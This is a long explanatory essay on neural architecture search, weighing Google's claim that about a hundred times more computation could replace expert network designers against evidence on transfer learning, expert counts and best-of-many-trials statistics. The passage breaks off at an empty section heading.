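# Computation in place of expert design: the argument for neural architecture search and its exchange rate

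## What network designers did, and what a search automates

Neural architecture search is a family of methods for designing, with little human involvement, neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and machine translation. A search program proposes a design, a computer builds and trains it, and the program uses the result to propose a better one, often thousands of times. The idea dates from the late 1980s. It drew wide attention after 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google Brain used it to produce networks about as accurate as the best that people had designed. In 2017 the group's leaders concluded that about a hundred times more computation could replace the scarce experts who design networks. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those experts did and how much of that work a search automates.

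### Networks, architectures and benchmarks

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Data such as the pixels of a photograph pass through a stack of layers, each of which does a simple calculation on the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces an answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The architecture is the choice of which operations the network contains and how they connect. A designer settles the architecture in advance, and training then sets the weights. During training, the network produces answers for examples whose correct answers are known, a formula measures how far off those answers were (the loss), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

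Researchers compare architectures on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled data that many groups share. A standard one for images is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. The network receives each picture as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, and has to choose one of the ten labels.

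Most networks for this kind of task are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds to some local pattern, such as an edge. The designer decides how tall and wide the filters are, how many each layer has, how far they move at each step (the stride), how many layers to stack, and whether some layers pass their output directly to layers much further on (skip connections).

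Someone who tries fifty layouts and keeps the one with the best test score has partly picked the layout that happened to suit those test pictures, so the score overstates how well it will do on new ones. The usual remedy, taught in Stanford's artificial intelligence course CS221, is to take some examples out of the training set, compare the candidates on those, and leave the test set alone. These examples form the validation set, and the share of them that a trained network classifies correctly is its validation accuracy. Designers and automated searches both use validation accuracy to choose between designs.

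In practice, people misused the test set a little, mostly without meaning to. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, argue that the race for the best published score led most research to use the test set as a validation set. They cite other researchers who assembled a fresh CIFAR-10 test set and found that the accuracy of several well-known architectures dropped by 4 to 15 percent. Small differences between CIFAR-10 scores are therefore somewhat suspect, whether the designs came from people or from a search.

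### The designer's cycle

Earlier image-recognition systems relied on features that experts had defined, such as rules for detecting corners or textures. Deep networks learn such features from data, which shifted the handwork to designing the networks themselves. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, describe this shift from designing features to designing architectures, and add that the new job "still requires a lot of expert knowledge and takes ample time". *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, also observes that some of the time once spent on features now goes into architectures.

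The hours designers spent did lower error rates. Krizhevsky reports an early convolutional network with an error rate of 18 percent on CIFAR-10, or 11 percent when the training set also included altered copies of the pictures. Among the later human designs that Zoph and Le list, Network in Network, from 2013, reached 8.81 percent, a 28-layer Wide ResNet reached 4.17 percent in 2016, and a 190-layer DenseNet reached 3.46 percent the same year. Better training techniques account for part of this improvement, but much of it came from people rearranging layers.

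Before designing a software tool for model builders, Cashman, Perer and colleagues (2019) interviewed four experienced ones for *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate*. Three of the four began a new task with a network they already knew worked, either from a publication or from one of their own earlier projects. Three then ran two kinds of experiment on it. In an ablation, they removed one component and retrained the network to see whether that component had mattered. In a variation, they replaced or resized a layer that the ablations had shown to be less useful. Two complained that the work was onerous because each version needed its own code. The sample is tiny and the interviews came slightly after the period in question, but the account fits what practitioners wrote elsewhere about the job.

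Suppose a designer takes a published twenty-layer network, trains it overnight, and finds that it labels 99 percent of the training pictures correctly but only 90 percent of the validation pictures. The network has memorised too much of the training set, so she might cut the number of filters, or switch off random parts of the network during training, and run it again. If validation accuracy rises to 91 percent, she keeps the change and tries another. If it falls, the night's training has only ruled out that change.

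In this cycle, the computer does the training, and the person guesses a layout, reads the result and chooses the next change. The quality of the network depends on those choices, but their basis is hard to explain. "We do it by intuition," Le told a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*. Gencoglu and colleagues use the field's joke name, "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. In their description, a professor hands the problem to several graduate students, who try things until a score improves and then invent a reason why it did. If that is a fair description, a good part of the expert's contribution was already slow trial and error. But experience also helped. The model builders in the interviews knew which published network to start from, and one preferred small networks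 as a baseline because experiments on them run faster. A student without that experience would spend many more nights on failed experiments.

In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) of Google argued for automation by pointing to the number of possible designs, about 10^10 for a typical ten-layer network. They do not show the calculation, but ten options for each of ten layers would give that number. At one minute of training per design, a single machine would need about 19,000 years to try them all. The count depends on which options are included. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that Zoph and Le had already run, each layer had four possible filter heights, four widths and four filter counts. That gives 64 combinations per layer and about 10^18 designs for ten layers, not counting skip connections.

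Le and Zoph also mentioned GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, whose design took "many years of careful experimentation and refinement". They count those years from the first convolutional networks, so the years include much earlier work by other people, and nobody can convert them into hours of researcher time.

### The search loop

Cashman and colleagues trace the wish to automate all this to 1989, when a group led by Miller complained that designing neural networks "is hard for humans" and proposed to evolve them with genetic algorithms, which copy, mutate and select candidate designs. Automation had some successes before Google's. An automatically tuned network beat human experts' designs in a 2015 competition, according to the survey *Exploring the Intersection between Neural Architecture Search and Continual Learning* (2022). The survey divides any architecture search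 into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation strategy. The search space is the set of architectures the search may consider, which people fix in advance. The algorithm picks candidates from that set, and the evaluation strategy scores them.

Zoph and Le's algorithm is a controller, itself a small neural network. For CIFAR-10 one turn of the loop ran as follows.

1. The controller proposes an architecture by writing it out as a string of choices: filter height for the first layer (1, 3, 5 or 7), filter width (the same options), number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), then the same again for the next layer. For each choice it assigns a probability to every option and draws one at random. Every choice depends on the ones before it.
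2. A computer builds the proposed network, which Zoph and Le call the child, and trains it from scratch on 45,000 pictures for 50 epochs.
3. The child classifies the 5,000 pictures in the validation set. The best accuracy from its last five epochs, cubed, becomes the reward. Cubing stretches the differences near the top: accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.
4. An update rule adjusts the controller's weights so that the choices behind high rewards become more probable, and the controller proposes again.

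The last step needs a special method, because no formula connects a filter width to the accuracy of a network that doesn't exist yet. Ordinary training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Here the only way to learn what a choice does is to build the network and see. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), which changes the controller's weights θ in proportion to

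(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

where m is the number of architectures in a batch, aₜ is the choice at position t in the string, P is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, Rₖ is the reward of the k-th architecture, and b is a running average of earlier scores. The gradient ∇ log P points in the direction that would make the choice more likely. If an architecture beats the recent average, the bracket is positive and every choice in its string becomes somewhat more likely. If it falls short, they all become less likely.

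All the choices in a string receive the same reward, so a good network with one poor layer reinforces that layer too. Only training many more networks, some with that layer and some without it, can correct the error. Zoph and Le note that the estimate has "very high variance", which is why they subtract the average b. The variance is also a large part of why the method needs to train so many networks.

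A trial consists of training and scoring one proposed architecture once. The CIFAR-10 search ran 12,800 trials. Trials run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at the same time. The computation a search uses is usually measured in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one GPU running for 24 hours, so ten GPUs running for three days use 30 GPU-days. Zoph and Le trained 800 child networks at once, each on its own GPU.

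Nearly all of that computation goes into training the child networks. Scoring a trained network on 5,000 small pictures is quick, and the controller, with two layers of 35 units, takes almost no computation to run. Computers already did the training when people designed networks. In a search, the controller also takes over the work that used to need a person, which was proposing and revising designs, including the tedious coding of each new version.

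The designers whom Cashman and colleagues interviewed started from a network that somebody had already shown to work, whereas the controller starts with small random weights. Its first proposals are therefore close to random, and it can learn which layouts are good only through trials. Its only prior design knowledge comes from the search space, since whoever wrote the list of options had already decided that a sensible network for CIFAR-10 consists of convolutional layers with filters of modest size.

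Google announced the method to the public in May 2017 under the name AutoML. The term already referred to automated machine learning in general, which also includes tasks such as cleaning data and choosing a type of model.

### How many experts there were

The case for automation assumed that few people could design networks. In November 2017 the *New York Times* reported that "by some estimates" only 10,000 people worldwide had the education, experience and talent to build the mathematics behind the new AI systems (excerpted in CITRIS's *Building A.I. that can build A.I*). Two months later Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, estimated in an interview that at most a few thousand people could build the very best deep-learning models, compared with 21 million software developers (reproduced on the blog pbokelly).

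The *Times* got its figure from Element AI, a Montreal company, as HR Dive reported. Other counts from those years range from under a thousand people to over 700,000. They appear in IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, and *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, a policy paper by Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019).

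| Estimate | Made by | Whom it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Tencent, 2017 | People able to steer the field | South China Morning Post |
| A few thousand at most | Fei-Fei Li, 2018 | Builders of the very best deep-learning models | pbokelly |
| About 5,000 | Element AI, 2018 | Researchers publishing and presenting at conferences | IndustryWeek |
| Fewer than 10,000 | Element AI, 2017 | People active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years | IndustryWeek |
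| About 22,000 | Element AI, 2018 | LinkedIn members with a PhD since 2015, AI terms in their profile and coding skills | IndustryWeek |
| At most 90,000 | Element AI, 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | IndustryWeek |
| 200,000 to 300,000 | Tencent, 2017 | Researchers and industry practitioners | IndustryWeek |
| Over 700,000 | Diffbot, by 2019 | People skilled in machine learning | Zwetsloot and colleagues |

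Zwetsloot and colleagues explain most of the spread by the lack of an accepted definition of an AI expert, and they conclude that no single number is correct. Google's own statements support this explanation. In 2016 Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, estimated that a "few thousand" of the company's 25,000 engineers were proficient in machine learning, according to an article that Machine Learning Times excerpted. If one company had that many, Li's estimate of a few thousand worldwide must refer to a far higher standard than proficiency. The counts also grew faster than anyone can train researchers. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Element AI's count of self-described AI professionals on LinkedIn had grown from 22,000 to more than 36,000 in a year, and a fair share of that increase must come from people rewriting their profiles.

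The people supplying the low figures also had products or services to sell. IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI's services look more attractive to customers who believe they can't hire experts. Element AI's chief executive answered that he wanted governments and universities to train more people. Li was speaking before Google launched a product for developers without that expertise.

AI specialists were clearly in short supply. HR Dive reports pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more, even for new PhDs, and Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a more than thirtyfold rise in demand for deep-learning skills on one job site between 2015 and 2017. But none of the counts isolates the people an architecture search would replace, who could design a better layout than the published ones. That group was probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, since the interviews suggest that even experienced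 model builders mostly started with somebody else's network.

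## The claim that a hundred times the computation could replace the expert

Google's leaders presented the shortage of experts as a problem that computers could solve. Between January 2017 and spring 2018, they made this argument to researchers, start-up founders, chip designers and cloud customers. They first presented the idea as a research question and later used it to describe a product.

### From a question to a product

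At the AI Frontiers conference in California in January 2017, Jeff Dean said that solving a problem with machine learning took expertise, data and computation, and asked, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reports the remark alongside a caution from Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal who in the 1990s had explored software that learns to learn. Bengio found the new results exciting but said the method needed such extreme computing power that it wasn't yet practical to think about lightening the experts' load or replacing some of them. Otkrist Gupta of the MIT Media Lab, who had worked on a similar system after frustrating hours of designing models by hand, expected that to change. He wanted to ease data scientists' workload and give them more time for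 "higher-level ideas".

Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further at the company's developer conference. In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, he described designing neural networks as an ability that "a few PhDs have today". He hoped that AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers design networks "for their particular needs" within three to five years, or by 2022 at the latest. Dean had asked whether people could do without the skill, whereas Pichai was offering to give it to far more people, each of whom would have their own network.

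Dean gave the factor of a hundred in mid-2017, in a talk to founders at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (*Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*). He hoped that data and perhaps "a hundred times as much compute" would be enough without an expert. He guessed that 10 million organisations had electronic data suitable for machine learning, while only about a thousand had hired experts to work on it. He gave no source for either number.

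He also turned the idea into a pair of equations, which he showed that August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, and again in spring 2018 at ScaledML, a machine-learning conference. The first describes current practice and the second what might replace it:

Solution = ML expertise + data + computation

Solution = data + 100X computation

The ScaledML slides, *Systems and Machine Learning* (posted in 2022), have the words "Can we turn this into" above the second equation and three question marks below it.

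By then Google was already selling a version of Dean's idea. In January 2018 it had launched Cloud AutoML, whose first service, AutoML Vision, let customers upload pictures through a drag-and-drop page and get back a trained image-recognition model. Google's announcement, *Cloud AutoML*, opened by claiming that only "a handful of businesses" had the talent and budgets to make full use of machine learning. Without the question marks Dean had attached to the idea, it promised customers a simple model in minutes, or one ready for real use in as little as a day.

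Dean's spoken version of the argument at ScaledML was bolder than the one from AI Frontiers. Hart (2018), in *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*, records him asking whether Google could get the human out of the loop "for solving every new problem". He kept the figure of 10 million organisations but raised the thousand to 10,000. The 10,000 were organisations that used machine learning in real products, a looser standard than having hired experts, so the change doesn't show a tenfold rise in one year. Dean made the argument again that spring in his keynote at Google's TensorFlow Dev Summit, with architecture search as his only example.

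### A hundred times what?

Dean never said what the hundred multiplies. Depending on the answer, the bill for one problem can differ by a factor of a hundred.

Dean's words at Y Combinator best fit a comparison with all the computation the expert would have used, including failed experiments. He said there that 50 or 100 experiments are already a lot for a person to keep in mind, whereas the search could run 12,000 in a weekend. That is 120 to 240 times as many, so "a hundred times" would be a fair round number. Le had started from a similar guess about how many more trials a program would need than a person.

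On one of the ScaledML slides, however, Dean wrote that techniques like AutoML "can multiply desired training computation by 5-1000X". The multiple seems to be relative to a single training run of the finished network. By that measure, 12,000 trials take 12,000 times the computation if each trial takes as long as the final training, and 1,000 times only if the final training takes twelve times as long as a trial. The second case is possible, since trials are usually cut-down runs, but it puts the search that Google was advertising at the top of a range that spans a factor of 200.

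A typical customer would have started from much less computation. Suppose a garden centre adapts a ready-made network to recognise flowers in its own pictures, which takes one hour on one GPU. A hundred times that is 100 GPU-hours, which is enough for a hundred one-hour trials but less than 1 percent of what the CIFAR-10 search used. If the baseline is instead the hundred one-hour experiments an expert would have run, a hundred times the computation is 10,000 GPU-hours.

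The ratio was also changing. In his Y Combinator talk, Dean mentioned known improvements to the algorithm that would cut the computation needed for a search tenfold, and within a year researchers, Dean among them, had published methods that cut it far more. The figure of one hundred is best read as a rough guess about one generation of search programs, and the question marks suggest that Dean saw it much the same way.

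### Three claims in one

The equation combines three claims that need different evidence: that a search can match expert designers, that it can let each organisation do without an expert, and that it is worth its cost.

Google had good evidence that a search could match the experts. The search nearly matched the best human design on CIFAR-10, and it produced a new building block for language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) that beat the published record. Dean's ScaledML slides include a chart, headed "AutoML outperforms handcrafted models", in which the searched networks are more accurate than hand-designed ones that use the same amount of computation. A label on the chart describes the hand-designed networks as years of effort by the world's top researchers.

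This claim holds only if the search space contains good designs, the search runs enough trials to find them, and the score captures what the designer wants. Dean acknowledged the last condition at ScaledML, where, according to Hart, he told the audience that automatic exploration depends on a good measure of what one really cares about. For labelled photographs, accuracy is such a measure. But the horizontal axis of his chart shows only the computation needed to run a finished network, not the computation used to find it, so readers can't judge from the chart whether the search was worthwhile.

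The claim that a search can spare each organisation an expert is the one that the 10 million organisations depend on, and it assumes a good deal more:

1. What keeps these organisations from using machine learning is that nobody there can design an architecture.
2. A network designed for their own data works noticeably better than a published one adapted to it.
3. They have enough labelled examples for a search to tell a good design from a lucky one.
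4. The staff they already have can do the rest of the project.

A search can beat every human designer on CIFAR-10 even if all four of these claims are false. Other people have already defined the benchmark's problem, labelled its pictures and agreed on how to score the results.

The claim also requires the computation to be cheaper than the expert, or cheaper than going without one, and no third option can beat both. Bengio's caution was about this claim. Dean himself told the Y Combinator audience that the method was only on the edge of practical, and only for tiny problems. He said the CIFAR-10 search took 12,000 trials of about an hour each, run on 700 GPUs over a weekend, which is around 1,400 GPU-days if the machines are busy for two full days. But MIT Technology Review had reported in May that Zoph and Le's experiments tied up 800 processors for multiple weeks, which is at least 11,200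 GPU-days. Zoph and Le's total probably included experiments that Dean left out, but a buyer in 2017 couldn't have estimated the cost of a search to within a factor of eight.

Dean's own figures show how far the plan was from serving everybody. If each of the 10 million organisations ran one search of 12,000 GPU-hours to solve a single problem, they would need 120 billion GPU-hours, or nearly 14 million GPUs running for a year. The tenfold improvement he expected would reduce that to 1.4 million GPUs.

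### One search per problem, or one network for many

Rachel Thomas answered Dean in the summer of 2018. She taught deep learning to programmers at fast.ai, a group that offers free courses and software. Thomas agreed that too few people could use machine learning, but she argued that most people didn't need a new architecture because they could use transfer learning.

In transfer learning, a developer starts with a network already trained on a large dataset, usually ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. The network's early layers have learned to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to things like wheels or dogs' faces. The developer keeps these layers' weights, replaces the final layer with one for the new labels, and trains briefly on the new pictures. A few hundred or a few thousand examples can be enough, because the network has already learned most of what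 it needs.

Thomas pointed out that transfer learning and architecture search rest on opposite assumptions. Transfer learning works to the extent that similar problems can share a network. Running a search for every problem makes sense only if each dataset has its own architecture that suits it much better than others, and she had seen no evidence of that. A new architecture also has no trained weights, so the customer loses the main benefit of transfer learning. She did not object to search itself, since a few researchers could run searches and publish the networks they found for everyone else to adapt.

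Some of Google's best evidence supports her. Dean told the Y Combinator founders that his team had taken the building block from the language search and used it, unchanged, to predict events from medical records, where it beat the standard design. He rightly meant this as praise for the search, but it also means that the hospital data didn't need a search of its own. Google's researchers also found NASNet's building block on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and then reused it for ImageNet.

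Thomas also argued that choosing an architecture is, in many projects, far from the hardest or slowest part. This argument counts against the first and fourth assumptions, and Google's own announcement gives it some support. Google said that more than 10,000 businesses already used its cloud AI services, including ready-made models for pictures, speech and translation. Many of those businesses must have started using machine learning without designing anything. Fiore-Gartland and Crisan (2021), who studied how companies used AutoML tools of all kinds, found that getting a model to work still took significant human labour.

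Thomas's last point was that Google gains if more computation is the answer, because it has more computers than almost anyone and rents them out. She added that this doesn't make the claim false. Google's interest does help explain the presentation. MIT Technology Review noted in 2017 that AutoML fitted Google's effort to win cloud customers from Amazon and Microsoft, and in Dean's ScaledML slides, Cloud AutoML is followed immediately by the heading "More computational power needed" and Google's own chips. Thomas had a smaller stake of her own, since fast.ai taught transfer learning.

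Le forecast the opposite outcome that autumn, in Synced's *A Conversation With Quoc Le*. His example was a flower recogniser built from about a thousand pictures. The usual method was to train a hand-designed network on ImageNet and adapt its weights to the flowers. A developer could also adapt a network whose architecture came from a search on ImageNet, or search on the flowers themselves, then train the winning design on ImageNet and adapt it. This third option weakens Thomas's point that a new architecture rules out transfer learning, though it requires an additional full round of ImageNet training. The last option was to search on the flowers without using ImageNet at all. Le predicted that this would produce the better networks within a few years, and he said his group's research already showed that it was better.

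He gave no figures, and he allowed that the best choice varied with the size of the dataset. For a thousand flowers the arithmetic is discouraging. If a network's true accuracy is p and the validation set holds n pictures, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 90 percent, the standard error of a network's measured accuracy is 0.4 percentage points on the 5,000 validation pictures of the CIFAR-10 search. On a validation set of 200 flower pictures it is 2.1 points, which is more than many real improvements in architecture add. A search that chooses among several thousand such scores is far more likely than an expert with fifty designs to keep a network that scored well by chance. A developer who adapts one well-tested network hardly runs that risk.

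Dean had already described another route when a Y Combinator founder asked about companies with much less data than Google. He called the usual transfer from ImageNet "kinda lame" because each adapted network still did only one thing. He wanted one giant model that could do thousands of tasks and draw on them to learn a new one from far fewer examples. It might have a trillion weights and use only 1 to 5 percent of them at a time. By 2019 he had combined this hope with AutoML. In the abstract of Dean (2019), *An Overview of Google's Work on AutoML and Future Directions*, he said he would sketch future AutoML systems that would use "massively multi-task learning" to solve new problems automatically.

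Such a model also replaces expert work with computation, but its developer uses an enormous amount once, and the garden centre uses very little. If it works, most organisations can get a good result without an architecture of their own, so the second assumption fails for them.

Thomas (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, presented at the workshop where Dean gave that talk, reported that fast.ai had helped 200,000 people without using any methods from the AutoML literature. The figure is her own and covers teaching and software as well as research, so some of those people may have done little with what they learned. But it is the same order of magnitude as Pichai's hundreds of thousands of developers, and it came a year before the earliest date he had given. The people fast.ai helped were using advanced networks that others had designed, which was what they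 needed for most purposes.

### What became of Cloud AutoML

In its launch announcement, Google credited AutoML Vision's accuracy to transfer learning as well as architecture search. Much of that accuracy must have come from transfer learning, or from a kind of search that needed far less computation, because 12,000 one-hour trials would occupy 500 GPUs for a whole day for each customer and could not be finished in minutes. Google reported that the service made fewer mistakes than its generic image-recognition models, which had not been trained on the customer's labels. The announcement didn't compare the service with a standard network adapted to the same pictures, which would have tested Thomas's argument.

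Google's original stand-alone AutoML services for pictures, tables, video and text closed in July and August 2024, according to Google Cloud. This was mostly a move to a newer platform, Vertex AI, which offered the same functions. But since 15 September 2024, anyone who wants a custom model to classify texts, pick out names or judge sentiment has had to prompt or fine-tune Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Customers could keep using their existing AutoML Text models only until 15 June 2025. AutoML Video ended on 31 July 2025, and Google directs its customers to Gemini as well.

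For text and video, then, Google adopted what Dean had hoped for in 2017 and stopped building a separate model for each customer's data. According to its migration guide, a customer fine-tuning Gemini on text must supply a file of training examples and, optionally, a second file of 10 to 256 validation examples, compared with the 5,000 used in the CIFAR-10 search. AutoML Text attached a confidence score to each answer but Gemini doesn't, so a company that used the scores to send doubtful cases to a person needs another way to identify them.

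For images the outcome is less clear. Google still offers AutoML for image classification, object detection and tables, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) still ranks its platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, among the leading AutoML tools. Customers can train a model there without writing code, so part of the promise to organisations without experts has held up. But Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* doesn't list architecture search among the steps that AutoML automates, which it gives as data preparation, model selection, tuning of training settings and deployment.

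Google sells architecture search separately, to a different kind of customer. In Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search*, the company warns customers that they can't "just bring [their] data" and expect a good result. It advises against a search when training data are limited, which rules out Le's example of a thousand flowers, and recommends trying conventional methods first. It also says buyers should have an in-house model-tuning team that knows which parts of an architecture are worth varying.

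Neural architecture search began as a way to do without experts, but it is now a tool for companies that already employ them. Google estimates that a typical search for such a company takes about 2,000 trials, costs $12,680, and saves at least six months of engineering time.

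## Many trials in place of an expert's judgement

Dean's factor of a hundred is easiest to understand as a count of trials. Le had made a similar estimate before the first search ran. He reasoned that a person with intuition and experience might have to train about a hundred networks to find a good one. An algorithm without either might need 10 to 100 times as many, or 1,000 to 10,000 networks. He told Synced that this hadn't seemed too bad, because Google already had the computers. He didn't expect the algorithm to match human designers and would have counted 80 percent of their performance as a success.

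### Counting both sides

The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks, or 128 for each of Le's hundred, slightly above his range. Other figures from the time are close to this. Zoph and Le allowed up to 15,000 trials for their language search. Dean's 12,000 experiments in a weekend, against a person's hundred, give a ratio of 120 to 1. A diagram of the search loop in Dean's ScaledML slides shows the figure 20K, which would make the ratio 200 to 1. The slogan's "100X computation" equation already appears in Dean's early 2017 slides for *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, a few months after Zoph and Le published the CIFAR-10 result.

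The number of architectures a human expert would try is much less certain. Le's figure of 100 was a guess, and in the same interview he said that an expert could try "hundreds". If the true figure is 300, the search needed only 43 times as many. We can't determine the true figure from published papers. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) complain that most researchers report a few best models and rarely say how many they explored.

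The machine count is also uncertain, though less so. Zoph and Le describe three versions of the CIFAR-10 search, each with different options for the controller, and one search trained 12,800 networks. If all three ran that long, the project trained 38,400 networks, or 384 for each of Le's hundred. So the exchange rate, which nobody measured, was probably between 40 and 400 to 1, and 100 to 1 is a reasonable middle estimate.

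### What the trials bought

On CIFAR-10 the search roughly drew level with human designers. In language modelling it beat them. The language task used the Penn Treebank, a small and much-used collection of English text, and the search looked for a better cell, the formula by which a network updates its memory after each word. The usual measure there is perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word that actually comes next, its perplexity over N words is

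exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 62 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely words. The table gives Zoph and Le's figures; lower is better for both measures.

| Task | Design | Designed by | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, 100 layers | People | 7.0 million | 4.10% error |
| CIFAR-10 | Searched network, 39 layers | Search | 7.1 million | 4.47% error |
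| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, 100 wider layers | People | 27.2 million | 3.74% error |
| CIFAR-10 | Searched network with added filters | Search, then people | 37.4 million | 3.65% error |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-BC, 190 layers | People | 25.6 million | 3.46% error |
| Penn Treebank | Best LSTM network | People | 51 million | 68.5 perplexity |
| Penn Treebank | Recurrent highway network | People | 24 million | 66.0 perplexity |
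| Penn Treebank | Searched cell | Search | 25 million | 64.0 perplexity |
| Penn Treebank | Searched cell, larger network | Search | 54 million | 62.4 perplexity |

In Zoph and Le's headline comparison for images, the searched network had an error of 3.65 percent, against 3.74 percent for a hand-designed DenseNet. The difference is nine pictures out of 10,000, and the standard error of either figure is about 19 pictures, so it is a tie. The searched network reached 3.65 percent only after people had added 40 filters to every layer. Before that its error was 4.47 percent, and a DenseNet of almost the same size did better. DenseNet-BC had a lower error than any of these, though Zoph and Le call that comparison inexact because DenseNet-BC uses a weight-saving technique that their network didn't.

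The language result is much stronger. At about 25 million weights, the cell found by search beat the best human design by 2 points of perplexity and ran more than twice as fast. The larger network extended the lead to 3.6 points. Zoph and Le then put the cell into Google's translation system, where it slightly raised the translation quality score even though engineers had tuned the system for the older LSTM (long short-term memory) cell.

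People had found the LSTM hard to improve. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) carefully tuned eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, and found none significantly better than the original after 5,400 training runs and about 15 years of processor time. Zoph and Le's search instead kept most settings fixed and tried thousands of different cells, most of which no person would have proposed.

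Le recalled that many people asked him why he had spent so many resources just to match human level. He answered that the experiment had shown that automation was possible, and that the rest was "just a matter of scale", meaning that more computation would give better results. His group then ran a larger search aimed at ImageNet, and he called the results promising. How far his answer holds depends on how much each further batch of trials improves the best design found.

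### The best of many draws

Suppose a program picks architectures blindly, and a fraction F(v) of all the architectures in the search space score below v. The chance that n independent picks all score below v is F(v) multiplied by itself n times:

P(best of n < v) = F(v)ⁿ

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives this formula for researchers who try many settings and keep the best. It builds on Dodge and colleagues' *Show Your Work* (2019), which recommends publishing the expected best score for each number of trials. Without those scores, a reader can't tell whether a result came from a better design or a longer search. A small model may look better than a big one after a few trials but worse after many.

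If accuracy is normally distributed, for example, with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of 100 architectures picked at random will have an accuracy of 92.5 percent on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 12,800 will average 93.9 percent, 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Running 128 times as many trials therefore raises the best accuracy by an average of 1.4 points.

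If the expert gets a hundred trials too, and her proposals average 91.4 percent with the same spread, her best will also score about 93.9 percent. In this example, a hundredfold increase in trials can replace an expert whose typical idea is 1.4 standard deviations better than a random one. Another hundredfold increase, to 1.28 million trials, adds only one more standard deviation to the best score.

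The number of trials needed to match an expert rises steeply with the expert's skill, because very good designs are rare in the tail of a normal distribution. Designs more than three standard deviations above the mean are 17 times as rare as designs more than two above it. Raising the threshold from three to four makes them another 43 times as rare, and from four to five another 110 times.

| Expert's advantage per proposal, in standard deviations | Blind trials that match her best of 100 | Multiple |
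|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 460 | 5 |
| 1.0 | about 2,600 | 26 |
| 1.4 | about 12,800 | 128 |
| 2.0 | about 180,000 | 1,800 |
| 3.0 | about 32 million | 320,000 |

On these assumptions, the exchange rate between computation and expertise depends on the designer's skill. A small search can replace a mediocre designer, but replacing an outstanding one may have required more computation than Google had available in 2017.

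Real scores don't follow a normal distribution. Radosavovic and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on CIFAR-10, 25,000 from each of four families, and found a small group of very good networks and a long tail of bad ones. They also repeatedly drew 100 networks and then 1,000 from the same family, and the larger draw contained the better network in 90 percent of cases. For any distribution, the expected figure is about 91 percent, because the best of 1,100 random networks has a 1,000 in 1,100 chance of being in the larger draw. A random search with 128 times as many trials as another will therefore nearly always find a better network, by a margin that depends on the shape of the distribution.

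*NAS-Bench-101* (2019) gives the whole distribution of accuracies for one small search space. Ying, Klein and colleagues trained each of its roughly 423,000 architectures on CIFAR-10 three times. Most exceeded 90 percent accuracy, and the best reached 94.32. Two cells modelled on famous human designs, ResNet and Inception, scored 93.12 and 92.95. More trials eventually stop helping, because no search can find a network better than the best one in the space. Random search is also slow to get close to that limit. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that 2,000 random trials in this space led on average to a network with 93.66 percent accuracy, about half a point below the best available choice. Ying and colleagues put the odds of finding one of the top designs with a single random pick at about 1 in 50,000. At those odds, even 12,800 picks would succeed less than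 a quarter of the time.

Radosavovic and colleagues also measured the effect of one good human idea, residual connections (a form of skip connection), by comparing networks that had them with otherwise identical plain networks. More than 80 percent of the networks with residual connections had an error below 8 percent, compared with about 15 percent of those without. If errors in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the groups would differ by about 1.9 standard deviations, and blind search would need roughly a thousand times as many trials to make up the difference. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that the better ideas in the field were worth more than the hundredfold increase in computation Dean had in mind.

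The advantage an expert gains from a new idea doesn't last, since anyone can add the idea to the search space once it is published. Dean made this point to the Y Combinator founders when one of them asked what would be left for machine-learning experts to do. A researcher who invents something interesting can add it to the search program's options, and the search then combines it with the others.

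### What learning adds

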